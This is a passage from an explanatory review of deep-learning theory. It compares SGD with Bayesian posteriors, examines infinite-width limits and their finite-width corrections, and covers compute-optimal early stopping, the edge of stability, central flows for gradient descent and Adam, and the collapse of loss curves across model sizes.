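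The reason is that one-pass SGD makes limited use of the labels. With squared error, the gradient from a new example is

(prediction − y) σ′(w·x) x

which depends on the label y only through y itself. For the teacher y = z³ − 3z, the average of yz is zero, so the labels alone give no hint of the direction. But the average of y³z is 324. A learner that cubed its labels could find the direction with a number of examples proportional to d.

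A second step on the same example has a similar effect. The first step adds a multiple of yx to the weights, which shifts w·x by an amount proportional to the learning rate, the label and the squared length of x. That squared length is about d, so a learning rate near 1/d produces a shift of order 1. When the example is used again, the slope σ′(w·x) therefore depends on y, and the new gradient contains terms in y² and y³ as well as y. A fresh example produces no such shift because its label has not yet affected the weights.

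Symmetric teachers remain difficult. If y = z², then z and −z give the same label, and no power of y is correlated with z. The learner gets no direct signal about the teacher's direction, so it has to amplify the small correlation between its initial weights and that direction, which takes longer as d grows.

The large language-model runs described earlier pass over their data about once, so they are closer to the one-pass setting. But reusing data does not remove every gap between gradient descent and the optimal learner. When Barbier and colleagues trained with a quarter of the data in each batch, 10,000 Adam updates used every example 2,500 times, yet the students with equal output weights still spent a long time on the plateau.

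### Where SGD comes close to the limit

SGD can also be nearly as efficient as the data allow. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) studies a teacher that sums many quadratic units, each with its own hidden direction. The directions are perpendicular, and their number grows with d, but more slowly than d. The j-th direction has strength j^(−a), so later directions contribute less.

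They first analyze gradient flow on the expected loss, which amounts to training on unlimited data. As in the saddle-to-saddle dynamics described earlier, the student learns the directions one at a time, each after a delay inversely proportional to its strength. If a = 1, it takes ten times as long to learn the tenth direction as the first, and the remaining directions then account for about 6% of the original error. After a hundred times as long as the first direction took, a student with at least a hundred units has learned a hundred directions, and about 0.6% of the original error remains.

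Each direction is learned abruptly, but together the small drops form a smooth curve. For a > 1/2, the error falls like

t^(−(2a−1)/a)

where t is the rescaled training time, until the student runs out of hidden units. With a = 1, this is 1/t. Many sudden transitions can therefore add up to the kind of smooth power law that developers see when they plot a language model's loss against computing power.

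Ben Arous and colleagues then prove the same law for a version of one-pass SGD that keeps the student's weight vectors perpendicular to each other. Its learning rate has to be slightly smaller than 1/d, so the number of examples needed grows a little faster than d. When all the directions are equally strong, the number of examples SGD needs grows with d and with the number of directions at the same rate as the minimum for any learner, apart from logarithmic factors.

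This is consistent with the results on specialization. A d × d matrix fully describes any quadratic function of the input, so the student never has to learn cubic or higher-order patterns. In the networks Barbier and colleagues studied, the student learned the quadratic part quickly. The long delay came from the higher-order parts, which a student could learn only by matching individual hidden units.

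### Modelling the algorithm itself

The replica method describes only the posterior. The theory of the information exponent describes SGD, but it can reduce the whole run to one number, m, because every example is new and the teacher has only one hidden direction. If a run reuses examples, the weights become correlated with the data they have already seen, and m is no longer enough to describe the run.

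Dynamical mean-field theory, a branch of statistical physics, handles this by replacing a very large network with one representative unit and the influence of everything else with a random force. The force must have the same statistics as the force that a large population of such units would produce. It also depends on the past, since what a unit learned from an example earlier affects how it reacts to that example later. Huang and Deng present the theory as a way to describe how a network's internal features change during training, whereas simpler infinite-width limits keep those features fixed.

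However, the equations rarely have a closed-form solution. They involve correlations between every pair of training steps, and responses, which measure how a small push at one step changes the unit at a later one. For 1,000 steps, each of these functions has up to a million entries, or up to ten billion if the theory also has to track every pair of 100 training examples. Researchers usually guess the statistics of the force, calculate how the representative unit would behave, update the statistics, and repeat until they stop changing. This gives a predicted training curve for one choice of learning rate, starting weights and data distribution, and researchers have to solve the equations again for any other choice.

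The usual version of the theory also holds the number of training steps fixed while the network grows without bound. It can therefore describe how a student reaches a plateau, but not an escape that takes longer and longer as d increases. For teachers with discrete output weights, the delay before specialization appears to grow with d in this way. The replica calculation still identifies the overlaps between student and teacher that a theory of training would have to track.

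## Do limits of infinite size describe networks of practical size?

Dynamical mean-field theory is one of many theories that are exact only for infinitely wide networks. These theories do not all describe the same limit, and the limits differ mainly in how much a network's internal features change during training.

### Fixed features and learned features

Consider a network with one hidden layer of N units:

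f(x) = (1/Z) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

The network's features are the outputs of its hidden units, φ(wᵢ·x), and the constant Z that divides their weighted sum determines how far they move during training. Suppose there are N = 10,000 hidden units. If Z = √N, the network divides the sum by 100, so training can change the output by about 1 by moving each output weight aᵢ only 0.01 in the helpful direction. The incoming weights wᵢ move just as little, so the features stay close to where they started. If Z = N, the network divides the sum by 10,000, and the weights have to move by about 1 to have the same effect. As N grows, the movement of each weight shrinks toward zero when Z = √N but not when Z = N.

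Theorists call the first case the kernel limit and the second the feature-learning or mean-field limit. A set of scaling rules called the maximal update parameterization (μP) extends the feature-learning limit to deep networks, including transformers.

The kernel limit takes its name from the tangent kernel:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The gradients are with respect to the parameters, so Θ measures how much a training step that raises the output for x′ also raises it for x. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proved that at infinite width this kernel does not depend on the random starting weights and stays constant during training. Under gradient flow on squared error, the output for any input x then follows a linear equation:

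df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ Θ(x, xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)

The sum runs over the training examples. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains that a constant kernel lets theorists solve for the whole course of training.

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) measured how closely finite networks follow the infinite-width limit. In ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 images of digits, the relative change in the tangent kernel during training fell roughly in inverse proportion to the network's width. A linear approximation around the starting weights also predicted the training of several larger networks well, including a wide image classifier.

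### Gradient descent and the posterior at infinite width

The kernel limit allows an exact comparison of gradient descent with Bayesian inference. Suppose the training set is a single example x₁ with label y, and the random starting network computes f₀. After gradient descent has converged, the network computes

f(x) = f₀(x) + r(y − f₀(x₁)), with r = Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁)

Training removes the whole error at x₁ and corrects the output at x by r times as much. A draw from the posterior has the same form, but with r = K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁), where K is the covariance of the outputs of random networks. This covariance defines the Gaussian process that Mingard and colleagues compared with SGD.

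The two kernels can differ a good deal, for example in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases and the usual scaling of the weights. If x and x₁ are perpendicular inputs of length 1, both kernels are 1/π between x and x₁, but for an input with itself K is 1 and the tangent kernel is 2. They differ because training the hidden weights doubles the response at x₁ but adds nothing at a perpendicular input. The table shows the resulting predictions for x over many random starts.

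| Method | Mean prediction at x | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.32y | 0.90 |
| Gradient descent on all layers | 0.16y | 0.92 |
| Gradient descent on the last layer only | 0.32y | 0.90 |
| Gradient descent on all layers, plus a fixed random function | 0.16y | 1.95 |

Gradient descent on all layers carries over half as much of the label as the posterior does. This difference remains even with infinite width, exact gradients and unlimited training time. The training method causes it, since Langevin dynamics with suitable weight decay would eventually reach the posterior.

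Lee and colleagues show that the trained networks' outputs still form a Gaussian process, but generally not the posterior of any probabilistic model. The two methods agree if gradient descent trains only the last layer and leaves the hidden layers at their random starting values, because the tangent kernel then equals K. Lee and colleagues also mention a possible exception when the two kernels are multiples of each other, as in linear networks without biases.

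He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, restored a Bayesian interpretation while training every layer. They add a random function, fixed during training, to each network's output. This function supplies the variation that the starting network lacks, so each trained network becomes a draw from a posterior whose prior has covariance Θ. This posterior differs from the original one, as the last row of the table shows. Its mean is the same as for ordinary training, but its predictions are less certain.

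### Corrections for finite width

Each layer of a finite network averages over a limited number of units, so the strength of the signal it passes on varies between random networks. These variations accumulate with depth. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calculates their effect on the fourth cumulant, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a Gaussian. In a ReLU network whose signal has variance 1, the fourth cumulant is about 15 times the ratio of depth to width. With ten layers of 1,000 units, it is 0.15, which corresponds to a random variation of about 22% in the signal's squared strength.

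The infinite-width description can therefore fail in a very deep network even if each layer is wide. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes the same ratio as controlling finite-width effects in general. While the ratio is small, the corrections grow linearly with depth and theorists can calculate them one order at a time. When it is close to 1, all orders contribute about equally, so a calculation that stops after a few terms is inadequate.

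The posterior can depart from the infinite-width limit much sooner than a random network does. If a network's signal is unusually strong, that affects its outputs on every example, so many examples together can reveal a deviation too small to notice in one. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) shows that for very wide linear networks, the posterior depends on

depth × number of examples / width

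With ten layers, 1,000 examples and a width of 100,000, this is 0.1, although the ratio of depth to width is only 0.0001.

The usual infinite-width limit keeps the number of examples fixed, so it cannot capture this effect. Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, considers this a serious limitation because the width and the number of examples are usually comparable in practice. Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, instead use the proportional limit, in which both grow while their ratio α = examples/width stays constant.

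For one hidden layer and noiseless labels, their result is simple. The posterior's mean prediction is the same as at infinite width, and its variance is multiplied by

q = ½[√((α − 1)² + 4αs) − (α − 1)]

The ratio s measures the size of the labels relative to the typical outputs of random networks. It would be about 1 if an infinitely wide random network had generated the labels. When s is 1, q is also 1 and width makes no difference. If there are as many examples as hidden units, q = √s, so the variance halves when s is 0.25 and doubles when s is 4. A narrower network therefore predicts better if s is below 1 and worse if it is above 1.

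Pacelli and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained with Langevin noise to predict numerical labels for images of digits and everyday objects. As predicted, whether test error rose or fell with width depended on s. They also predicted that a stronger prior on the output weights would lower error at every width, and experiments confirmed this. They conjecture that the result for one hidden layer is exact, but their theory for deeper networks is an approximation. In ReLU networks, s rises quickly with depth. With 100 examples and α = 0.1, finite networks beat the infinite-width prediction only on digits and only with fewer than three hidden layers.

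For one hidden layer, this theory rescales K by a single number and leaves the relative similarities between inputs unchanged. It therefore corrects the uncertainty of a network with fixed features but does not explain how a network learns better ones. It also assumes that training has reached equilibrium with zero training loss, which is impossible when the network has far too many examples to fit. Language models, with widths in the thousands and trillions of training tokens, are well outside this regime. Barbier and colleagues let the number of examples grow with the square of the width, which is closer to practice.

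### Do networks of different widths agree?

If a real network is close to an infinite-width limit, making it wider should change little. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They used μP, a parameterization that preserves feature learning in the infinite-width limit, because several earlier studies had found that the kernel limit describes realistic deep networks poorly. They mostly trained on fresh data or made only a few passes over the data, and used the widest network they could train as a stand-in for an infinitely wide one.

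| Data | Width needed for nearly the same loss curve | Training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | About 128 | One pass |
| ImageNet (photographs) | About 512 | Four passes, with varied images |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia text) | About 4,000 | One pass |

At large widths, networks had similar average loss and gave similar outputs on individual test examples. Their hidden units also had similar distributions of activity, and transformers had similar attention patterns. Training had clearly changed the distributions of activity from where they started, so this is good evidence that networks of ordinary width can approach a limit in which features still change.

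On the harder tasks, the agreement weakened as training continued. Narrow networks matched the loss of wide ones at first and then fell behind. The wider the network, the longer it kept up. The width needed to approximate the limit therefore depends on how long the network is trained. Vyas and colleagues note that their results concern a fixed training time and do not cover limits in which width and training time grow together, as happens when developers build larger models.

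Random differences between starting weights explain only part of the gap between narrow and wide networks. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes the effect of those differences, but the average still did worse than a single wide network. Vyas and colleagues traced this to the tangent kernel, which determines how quickly a network learns different patterns. In a simple network with nearly fixed features, width hardly affected these speeds, but when the network was narrower, more of the target function lay in the slowly learned patterns. The final kernels of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-5m showed a similar difference.

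The simplest finite-width theory, which expands around the feature-learning limit, predicts that the excess loss falls like 1/N, where N is the width. Late in training on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the excess loss did follow a power of 1/N, but the exponent depended on the task and differed clearly from 1. If the exponent were 1/2, for example, halving the excess loss would take four times the width instead of twice. A first-order correction that works early in training may therefore be badly wrong later.

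Repeating the data caused further differences between widths. With many passes over 200,000 images, the widest networks still differed in training loss, although their test performance converged. When Vyas and colleagues randomized half the labels in a smaller set, test performance also varied with width, and some averages of narrow networks did better than averages of wide ones.

Agreement between widths shows that a limit exists, but not that any theory predicts it correctly. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* tested a theory's predictions more directly in 2026. It calculated how similar a recurrent network's internal states at different times would be at infinite width, then measured those similarities in finite networks trained to produce a wave. The match improved with width and was good at large finite widths. But the task was small, and the networks were trained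 with Langevin noise.

### Bayesian theories of feature learning

Some recent theories are meant to predict which features a network will have after training, without following the training. They start from the posterior and reduce it to a few quantities that theorists can calculate. Langevin dynamics samples the posterior in the long run, so experiments with Langevin noise test whether this reduction is accurate. Testing whether the posterior describes practical training requires experiments with an ordinary optimizer.

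Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, studied networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units. The main task was sparse parity, with 35 input coordinates and a label equal to the product of four of them. The simplest version of the theory uses the mean-field approximation described earlier, so every unit's weights come from the same distribution.

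The theory predicted that feature learning would begin abruptly once there was enough data or little enough noise. This happened in Langevin-trained networks, at roughly the predicted point. But after the change, their error fell much faster than predicted. Only nine of the 512 units had become strongly correlated with the target, and these had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs. The theory largely misses this specialization because it assumes that all units share one distribution and are subject to the same average force.

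Göring and colleagues repaired the theory by giving the weights on each input coordinate their own adjustable prior variance. In a wide network, the penalty on a weight is then approximately

w²/(2 × average of w² for that input)

If the weights on a relevant input grow, the penalty on them weakens, which lets them grow further. The weights on irrelevant inputs stay small and keep a strong penalty. With this change, the theory's predictions closely matched the error of Langevin-trained networks across a range of data set sizes and noise levels. With unlimited data and a small initial advantage for the relevant inputs, irrelevant inputs provably no longer lower the amount of noise at which learning can begin.

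The actual networks had no adjustable prior, so the new variances are a substitute for interactions between units that the simple theory leaves out. Selecting inputs in this self-reinforcing way is enough to reproduce the results. It is less clear whether the substitute would also work when the target depends on many inputs, and Göring and colleagues say it may suit sparse tasks best. They also leave open how the posterior relates to the course of training.

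*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* compares recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every time step, with deep networks, which have separate weights in each layer. If the network sees an input only at the start and a label only at the end, the theory predicts that both kinds form the same internal representations when the labels are weak relative to the typical size of the weights. Above a threshold label strength, the recurrent network's states at different times become correlated, while the states in the deep network's different layers do not. Measurements on Langevin-trained linear networks of width 2,048 closely followed the predicted curve.

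This difference affects generalization when the network must produce a whole sequence. Given labels for only some time steps of a wave, the recurrent network filled in the missing values, while the deep network predicted values near zero at those steps. The paper tests these ideas on very small tasks and mostly in linear networks. It also describes Langevin noise as a crude replacement for mini-batch noise, so its experiments do not show that SGD would produce the same representations.

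Of these three theories, only the one in *Phase Transitions in Attention* was tested with ordinary Adam training. It predicts how many training sequences an attention layer needs before it learns to copy the previous token. The researchers trained ten networks for each data set size. With softmax attention, every Adam run reached the best minimum, so the agreement with the posterior did not depend on which runs they kept.

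With linear attention, the Adam runs split into two groups, one of which got stuck at a higher loss. The researchers discarded the stuck runs before comparing the rest with the theory. They selected runs by loss alone, not by whether the attention patterns matched the prediction, which makes the comparison fairer. Still, the result shows only that the theory describes Adam's successful runs, and the theory cannot predict how often Adam will get stuck.

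The Langevin runs also depended partly on Adam, because the researchers saved time by starting them from the weights Adam had found. A run of limited length can stay near its starting point. The networks were unusually wide for their task, with a model dimension of 10,000 for sequences of 25 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of five. The experiment therefore supports the infinite-width calculation under favourable conditions, but does not show how well the calculation would work when the width is small relative to the number of patterns a network has to learn.

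## What changes when training stops before it converges?

Developers planned the large training runs described earlier around a fixed number of tokens, often about one pass over the data. When such a run ends, the network may not be at a minimum of the loss, and its weights may not have reached an equilibrium.

### How much loss is left

Stopping early makes sense because the same computing power could train a larger network. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so halving the number of tokens pays for twice as many parameters. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, analyze this trade-off with a formula that fits many networks trained at a constant learning rate:

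L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

Here t is the number of training tokens and p is the number of parameters, both in suitable units. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited tokens and parameters, and the rest is the reducible loss. For a fixed budget, L is lowest when μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν), which makes the training term t^(−μ) equal to ν/μ times the size term p^(−ν).

For transformers with 10 to 80 million parameters that predicted chess moves, Qiu and colleagues estimated this ratio as 1.02, so the training term makes up about half (1.02/2.02) of the reducible loss. According to the formula, training the same network for longer could remove that half. The figure is only a rough guide to large runs, because these networks are much smaller than a modern language model and the estimate does not account for learning-rate decay.

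The same formula implies that a bigger budget does not bring training closer to convergence if developers always divide the budget in the best way. The training term stays at half of the reducible loss at every size. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to use often train it for longer. The smaller Olmo 3 model, for example, was trained on about forty times the reference number of tokens per parameter. If μ were 0.3, training the chess networks forty times as long would cut the training term to a third of its size, but that term would still make up a quarter of the reducible loss.

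### Which arguments depend on convergence

When training stops early, the weights can have converged in some directions but not in others. Where the loss has curvature a, gradient descent with learning rate η takes about 1/(ηa) steps to shrink the distance from the minimum by a factor of e. With a learning rate of 0.01, this takes 100 steps if the curvature is 1 and 100,000 steps if it is 0.001. Huang and Deng report that trained networks typically have a few large curvatures and many close to zero, so the weights can settle in the steep directions long before the flat ones. The assumption of equilibrium is therefore least safe in the flat directions, and singular learning theory differs from older theories mainly in how it treats those directions.

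| Result | What it needs | What an early stop changes |
|---|---|---|
| Watanabe's free energy formula | A posterior | It still describes a Bayesian learner with the same data, but the run may be far from that learner |
| Local learning coefficient as an exact exponent | A local minimum | The definition does not apply at the final weights |
| Hennick and De Baerdemacker's tempered posterior | An approximate steady state | The run may end before it reaches one |
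| Larsson's motion toward singular points | A start at zero loss | A language model never gets there |
| Causal states and the entropy rate | A stationary source | Nothing, because they describe the source |
| Saddle-to-saddle dynamics | A known starting point and learning rule | Nothing, because the theory covers every moment of training |

Hennick and De Baerdemacker omit early training from their analysis because it does not affect the steady state. That is reasonable for a very long run, but in a short one early training may determine the outcome. Larsson's method also works for connected sets of local minima, and he asks whether a similar structure could govern motion among points that are only nearly minimal. If so, his theory would be closer to language models.

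Theories of the training path can predict what a network has not yet learned when training stops. In the earlier linear example, gradient flow learned the stronger component at time 2.5 and the weaker one at time 6.9. A run that stopped at time 4 would have learned the stronger component and almost nothing of the weaker one. The posterior for the same data does not depend on training time.

### The edge of stability

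Even without noise, gradient descent often does not settle smoothly into a minimum. Suppose the loss is ½Sx², where S is the curvature. Each step of full-batch gradient descent changes x to

x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

If the curvature S is greater than 2/η, the factor 1 − ηS is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9 and the oscillation dies out. At 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and after 50 steps x is about 117 times as large.

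On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges if the largest curvature exceeds 2/η. In neural networks, the largest curvature usually rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, an image classifier trained with a learning rate of 0.01, for which 2/η is 200. Its largest curvature reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to oscillate and the loss rose, but the curvature soon fell below 200 and the oscillation shrank. This cycle repeated while the loss fell over the long run.

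The oscillation lowers the curvature in the same way that batch noise makes weights drift toward the wider parts of a valley, by moving the weights off the valley floor.

The learning rate limits which minima gradient descent can stay at. In an earlier example, one minimum had curvatures of 1 and 16, another had curvatures of 5 and 5, and the posterior was 25% denser at the first. With a learning rate of 0.2, gradient descent is unstable at any minimum with a curvature above 10. It is therefore unstable at the first minimum, even though the posterior is denser there, and stable at the second.

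### Central flows

The exact oscillations are hard to predict, but Cohen and colleagues found that their average effect is much simpler. Suppose that near the current weights the loss behaves like

L = −0.01x − 0.01z + ½xy²

The curvature in the y direction is x. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 raises x and z at the same rate until x reaches 200, and then y begins to oscillate. The gradient in the x direction is −0.01 + ½y², which averages zero when y² averages 0.02. From then on, x stays near 200 while z keeps growing as before.

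A central flow is a differential equation for this averaged path. When a single direction oscillates, it is

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S), with σ² = −2 ∇S·∇L/‖∇S‖²

Here w stands for the weights, S is the largest curvature, and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. Cohen and colleagues chose σ² so that the curvature stays exactly at 2/η, which gives σ² = 0.02 in the example. The central flow follows the gradient but leaves out the part of the motion that would push the curvature past 2/η. If several directions oscillate at once, a matrix replaces σ². When the curvature is below 2/η, the central flow is the same as gradient flow.

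Cohen and colleagues compared the flow with actual training in six kinds of small network. A convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer classified a subset of a standard image dataset, and an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba network sorted sequences. The flow generally stayed close to the averaged weights, much closer than gradient flow did, and predicted the averaged loss and the size of the oscillations.

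The match was worse with large learning rates and with ReLU units, and often worse with log loss, which language models use, than with squared error. The derivation is informal, and the theory assumes the rise in curvature without explaining it. All the experiments used the full training set at every step. Other researchers have seen similar behaviour with mini-batches, but Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear whether SGD oscillates around any fixed path.

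The averaged path relies on a local and temporary equilibrium. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) separates three time scales. The weights jump from side to side at every step, the size of the jumps rises and falls over many steps, and the centre of the oscillation drifts more slowly still. A central flow averages over the two faster motions. In a network with two oscillating directions, Regis and Chewi found that averaging over about 250 steps was enough for the oscillations to match the central flow's prediction closely. This kind of theory requires the faster motions to balance, but the slow drift can still be under way.

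The oscillation also affects measurements made at a checkpoint. In the example, the loss at the oscillating weights is on average 2 higher than the loss at their centre. An LLC estimate made at a checkpoint high on the valley wall is therefore too low, as it is at any other checkpoint from which the loss could still fall.

### Adam and weight decay

Cohen and colleagues also derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. When RMSProp starts to oscillate, the gradients grow, so its steps shrink, which helps restore stability. The oscillation also pushes the weights toward lower curvature, as it does in plain gradient descent.

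As a result, the learning rate a developer sets is a poor guide to the steps RMSProp takes. In the limit of a large learning rate, doubling it doubles the oscillations and quadruples the running average of squared gradients, which leaves the actual steps unchanged. Formulas that derive SGD's temperature from its learning rate could therefore be badly wrong for an adaptive method.

Regis and Chewi extended central flows to momentum, Adam and AdamW. For Adam, the threshold applies to the curvature after Adam has rescaled each parameter, and it is

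2(1 + β₁)/(η(1 − β₁))

where β₁ controls how slowly the running average of the gradient changes. At the usual value of 0.9, this is 38/η. Regis and Chewi tested the flows on three networks with at most about 157,000 parameters, using 5,000 images and the full data set at every step. With Adam, the rescaled curvature of all three stayed within a few percent of 38/η, and the central flow tracked the weights better than an equation that ignores oscillation. The comparisons covered only a few thousand steps around the point where oscillation began.

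Weight decay lowers this threshold only slightly, multiplying it by 1 − ηζ/2, where η is the learning rate and ζ is the weight-decay coefficient. With η = 0.001 and ζ = 0.1, the threshold falls by 0.005%.

Weight decay has a larger effect on the comparison with a posterior. In Langevin dynamics, it acts as a Gaussian prior, and Larsson shows that his results survive it with an extra pull toward zero along the set of minima. AdamW shrinks the weights directly, without passing the decay through Adam's rescaling. If its weights came to rest, they would satisfy

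∇L = −ζ√ν w

for each weight w, where ν is the running average of that weight's squared gradient. This is the condition for a minimum of the loss plus a penalty of ½ζ√ν w². A weight whose typical gradient is ten times larger therefore gets a penalty ten times stronger. A prior has to be fixed before the data arrive, but this penalty depends on the data and changes during training.

### Loss curves that collapse

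Loss curves can be very regular even when training stops before it converges. Qiu and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes on chess games and on small images treated as sequences, and fully connected networks on an artificial regression task. They gave each network close to the best number of tokens for its size. When they rescaled each loss curve so that both the training time and the reducible loss equalled 1 at the end, the curves for different sizes matched almost exactly.

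The earlier formula explains this for a constant learning rate. If x is the fraction of training completed and r = ν/μ, the rescaled loss is

(r x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

which does not contain the number of parameters. With r = 1.02 and μ = 0.3, every network has 12% more reducible loss halfway through training than at the end.

The collapse depends on how training scales with model size. When Qiu and colleagues increased tokens too quickly with model size, using an exponent of 1.2 instead of 1.02, the curves separated. The curves also separated when they used the same learning rate for all widths instead of following μP, even among small networks whose final losses were almost identical.

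These results add to the evidence on infinite-size limits. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks of different widths for the same time, the narrow ones eventually fell behind. Qiu and colleagues increased training time along with network size, and networks of different sizes agreed for the whole run. However, their largest network had only about 80 million parameters, and the result covers only the average loss.

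### What learning-rate decay does

Lowering the learning rate to zero made the rescaled loss curves of different networks collapse even more tightly. For up to the last half of training, they differed by less than a single network's loss varied between random seeds. Part of the reason is that dividing each curve by its own final loss cancels the noise the run has already accumulated. This leaves only the noise still to come, which a small learning rate keeps low.

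Qiu and colleagues also used a simple model to predict how a schedule changes the loss. For a quadratic loss, batch noise raises the loss by about a quarter of the learning rate times the total variance of the gradient. They replaced the quarter with an adjustable constant. With that constant set to 0.21, the model predicted the loss curves of the image transformers well for different schedules, sizes and training lengths. Much of the fall in loss during learning-rate decay therefore comes from removing noise, so a sudden drop then need not mean that the network has moved to a new kind of solution.

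Learning-rate decay also makes it harder to describe the final weights by a single temperature. In the quadratic bowl analysed by Mandt and colleagues, the variance of the weights is proportional to the learning rate. A tenfold decay, like the one in the DeepSeek runs, would eventually reduce the variance tenfold, but the weights take ten times as many steps to adjust at the lower rate. Steep directions can reach the new variance before training ends, while flat ones may keep most of the spread they had at the higher rate.

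### Extending equilibrium theories or following the path

A theory of unfinished training can either adapt the equilibrium theories to points along the training path, as the local Bayesian model does, or describe the path itself. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory of the second kind, which it calls learning mechanics, is already emerging. Learning mechanics is meant to predict coarse quantities, such as the loss and the largest curvature, for typical networks. The paper's evidence includes exactly solvable networks, infinite-size limits, scaling laws, the edge of stability, and similar behaviour across different architectures. The paper also argues that a theory of training that divides its budget optimally probably needs data and model size to grow together. An infinitely large network with a fixed data set can fit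 the data perfectly, so it cannot show how loss depends on size.

Much of this theory does not exist yet. Simon and colleagues say that nobody can reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws from the data and the architecture, or explain quantitatively why curvature rises in realistic networks. They also list a full account of stochastic and adaptive optimizers, the methods developers use, as unfinished work. Dynamical mean-field theory can follow feature learning over time, but it requires considerable computation.

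Singular learning theory answers different questions from the approach of Simon and colleagues, who regard its practitioners as pursuing the same goal with different tools. Researchers can use free energies to work out which of two solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer, without simulating any training. But they can't use them to work out how many steps SGD would need to get from one solution to the other, which matters if training stops first. A central flow does follow the motion of the weights, but computing it requires repeated measurements of the curvature and its derivatives along the way, which was feasible for Cohen and colleagues only on small networks. They also treat the loss as a black box, so their theory can predict where the weights go without explaining what the network has learned.
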